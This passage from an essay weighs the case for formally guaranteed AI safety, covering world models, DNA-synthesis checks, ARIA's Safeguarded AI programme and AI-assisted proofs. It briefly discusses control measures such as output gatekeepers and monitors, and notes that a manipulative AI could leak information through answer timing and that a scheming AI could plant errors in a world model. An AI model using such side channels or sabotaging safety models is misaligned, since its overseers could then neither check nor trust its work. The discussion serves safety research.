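Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. The same reasoning answers the demand for complete starting data. The tank's proof covers every initial level from 0 to 100 litres, so nobody has to know the exact level.

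One of Ammann's illustrations is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot then played well enough to beat beginners. This shows that a rough model can be useful, but a guarantee would also require a certified limit on the model's error, which Ammann notes this simplification lacks.

The boldest example concerns dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann replies that ruling out infection only requires checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the pair could let the virus in. This check is conservative, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it may still miss dangerous sequences. HIV has to bind two different proteins on a human cell, one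 after the other, and a check on single pairs could miss such a route, much as a check on single agents misses Spera's unsafe coalitions. A sequence that codes for a toxin could also do harm without infecting anyone.

Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring proof that DNA-synthesis machines make only safe products would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, says that this was never the plan. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This claim is much more modest, and more plausible, because it leaves the biological judgement to biologists. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that proposal.

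Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible despite its complexity, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's predictions might also be in a form that no human could audit.

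Ammann relies more on choosing the right domains. Power grids, supply chains and some research processes are well understood, and many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Ammann grants that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Where an AI might manipulate its users, the verifier could require a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could convey more.

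Ammann also largely agrees that the parameters of large models are intractable, which is why the proposal checks outputs instead. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular machine, but accepts that the hardware would have to be trustworthy too. To handle errors in the world model, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which engineers already use. In response to the objection that justifying a world model is the hard part, Ammann argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people examine them.

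In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The objection seems right about the overall case, though securing a power grid would be worthwhile even if it did nothing to make a chatbot safe. Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

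### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most likely source of a demonstration was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme from its start in 2024. The plan was to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

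ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for building formal models and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes this change to AI progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

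Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. In September 2026, ARIA was inviting applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis, according to its *Funded projects* page. In early December, its *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the programme as open. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's reasons do not include a finding that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. The first round of physical projects may run to its scheduled end, and the thesis still includes the aim of returning to such systems as the tools mature. But the cancelled round would have been a larger test of the disputed claim. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. That would be valuable, but it would do little to settle the dispute, because Dickson already accepts that engineers can prove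 things about software.

### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs but doubts that it will help with models and data in time. The help with proofs has come quickly. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that success rates for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI succeeded in producing verified code in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Claude's proofs about the OSS-Verify libraries followed in 2026.

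AI can also reduce the work of building models. Ammann expects it to draft parts of a world model, search the scientific literature and find counterexamples that expose a missing condition. Ammann would not let AI build the whole model, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then introduce the errors that the model is supposed to catch.

For the tank, an AI could prove results for second inlets of every size, with and without a drain. The owner would learn from the proofs to measure the flows through the inlet and the drain. But the proofs would be the same whether or not there was a second inlet pipe behind the hedge. An AI with a camera could help look for one, and the safety case would include its observations, which could be wrong, as evidence for an assumption.

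Modelling a real industry takes a lot of such observation. According to ARIA, one Safeguarded AI team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Making proofs easier to produce does not shorten those interviews. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

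A world model can also predict well and still be inadequate for a safety argument. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a University of York post, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility or degraded sensors would affect a particular car, which is a causal question.

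Suppose the tank has a warning light, and the caretaker opens a drain whenever it comes on. A model trained on the logs would learn that the level falls after the light comes on, and it would predict accurately while the caretaker was there. If the caretaker were away, the model would still predict a falling level when the light came on, but the tank would overflow.

Zou says a model that supports assurance must represent its assumptions, uncertainty, causal relationships and operating limits, and the conditions under which a safety claim stays valid. Zou also warns that the simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case may each contain a different version of these. Zou doesn't say in the post how accurate a model must be, and it is hard to see how any general threshold could work, since a 2-litre error matters at 99 litres and hardly at all at 20.

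### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Part of the dispute is about what "provable" and "guaranteed" mean. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, however clever the AI is. Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI does not promise 100% safety. A guarantee can be a proof that two subsystems never run at once, or that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit. Ammann also counts as guarantees calculations that would reach the right bound only if they ran long enough. If such a calculation stops early, its estimate may be wrong because it has missed a whole class of outcomes.

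All of Ammann's examples are abstract guarantees, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can turn them into operational ones. Both sides can be right. Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee, but this applies only to an unconditional guarantee about the world. If a guarantee depends on an assumption, monitoring is needed to detect when the assumption fails. Still, "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a conditional result, and one researcher who works on the approach makes a similar point in a comment on Ammann's reply.

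Other disagreements would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by "guarantee". One is whether anybody can build a model of an open setting that is cautious enough to be sound and still permits useful actions. A model in which anything might happen next is sound, but nobody can use it to certify that an action is safe. Ammann thinks useful models are within reach with AI's help, while Hatfield-Dodds finds the idea laughable. Working systems could settle the question one domain at a time.

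They also disagree about how much of the danger lies in domains that suit the method. Another commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work AI could do under such restrictions, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds asks whether a proof adds enough to threat modelling to be worth the effort. Both methods need the same list of things that could go wrong, and a proof cannot add an item that nobody thought of, but it can show that the planned defences are not enough for the items on the list. Somebody who had listed the second inlet might well have only lowered the filter's limit, whereas an attempted proof would fail until there was a drain. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the argument for skipping them gets weaker, but Hatfield-Dodds's point about the world model gets stronger, because justifying that model becomes a larger share of the remaining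 work.
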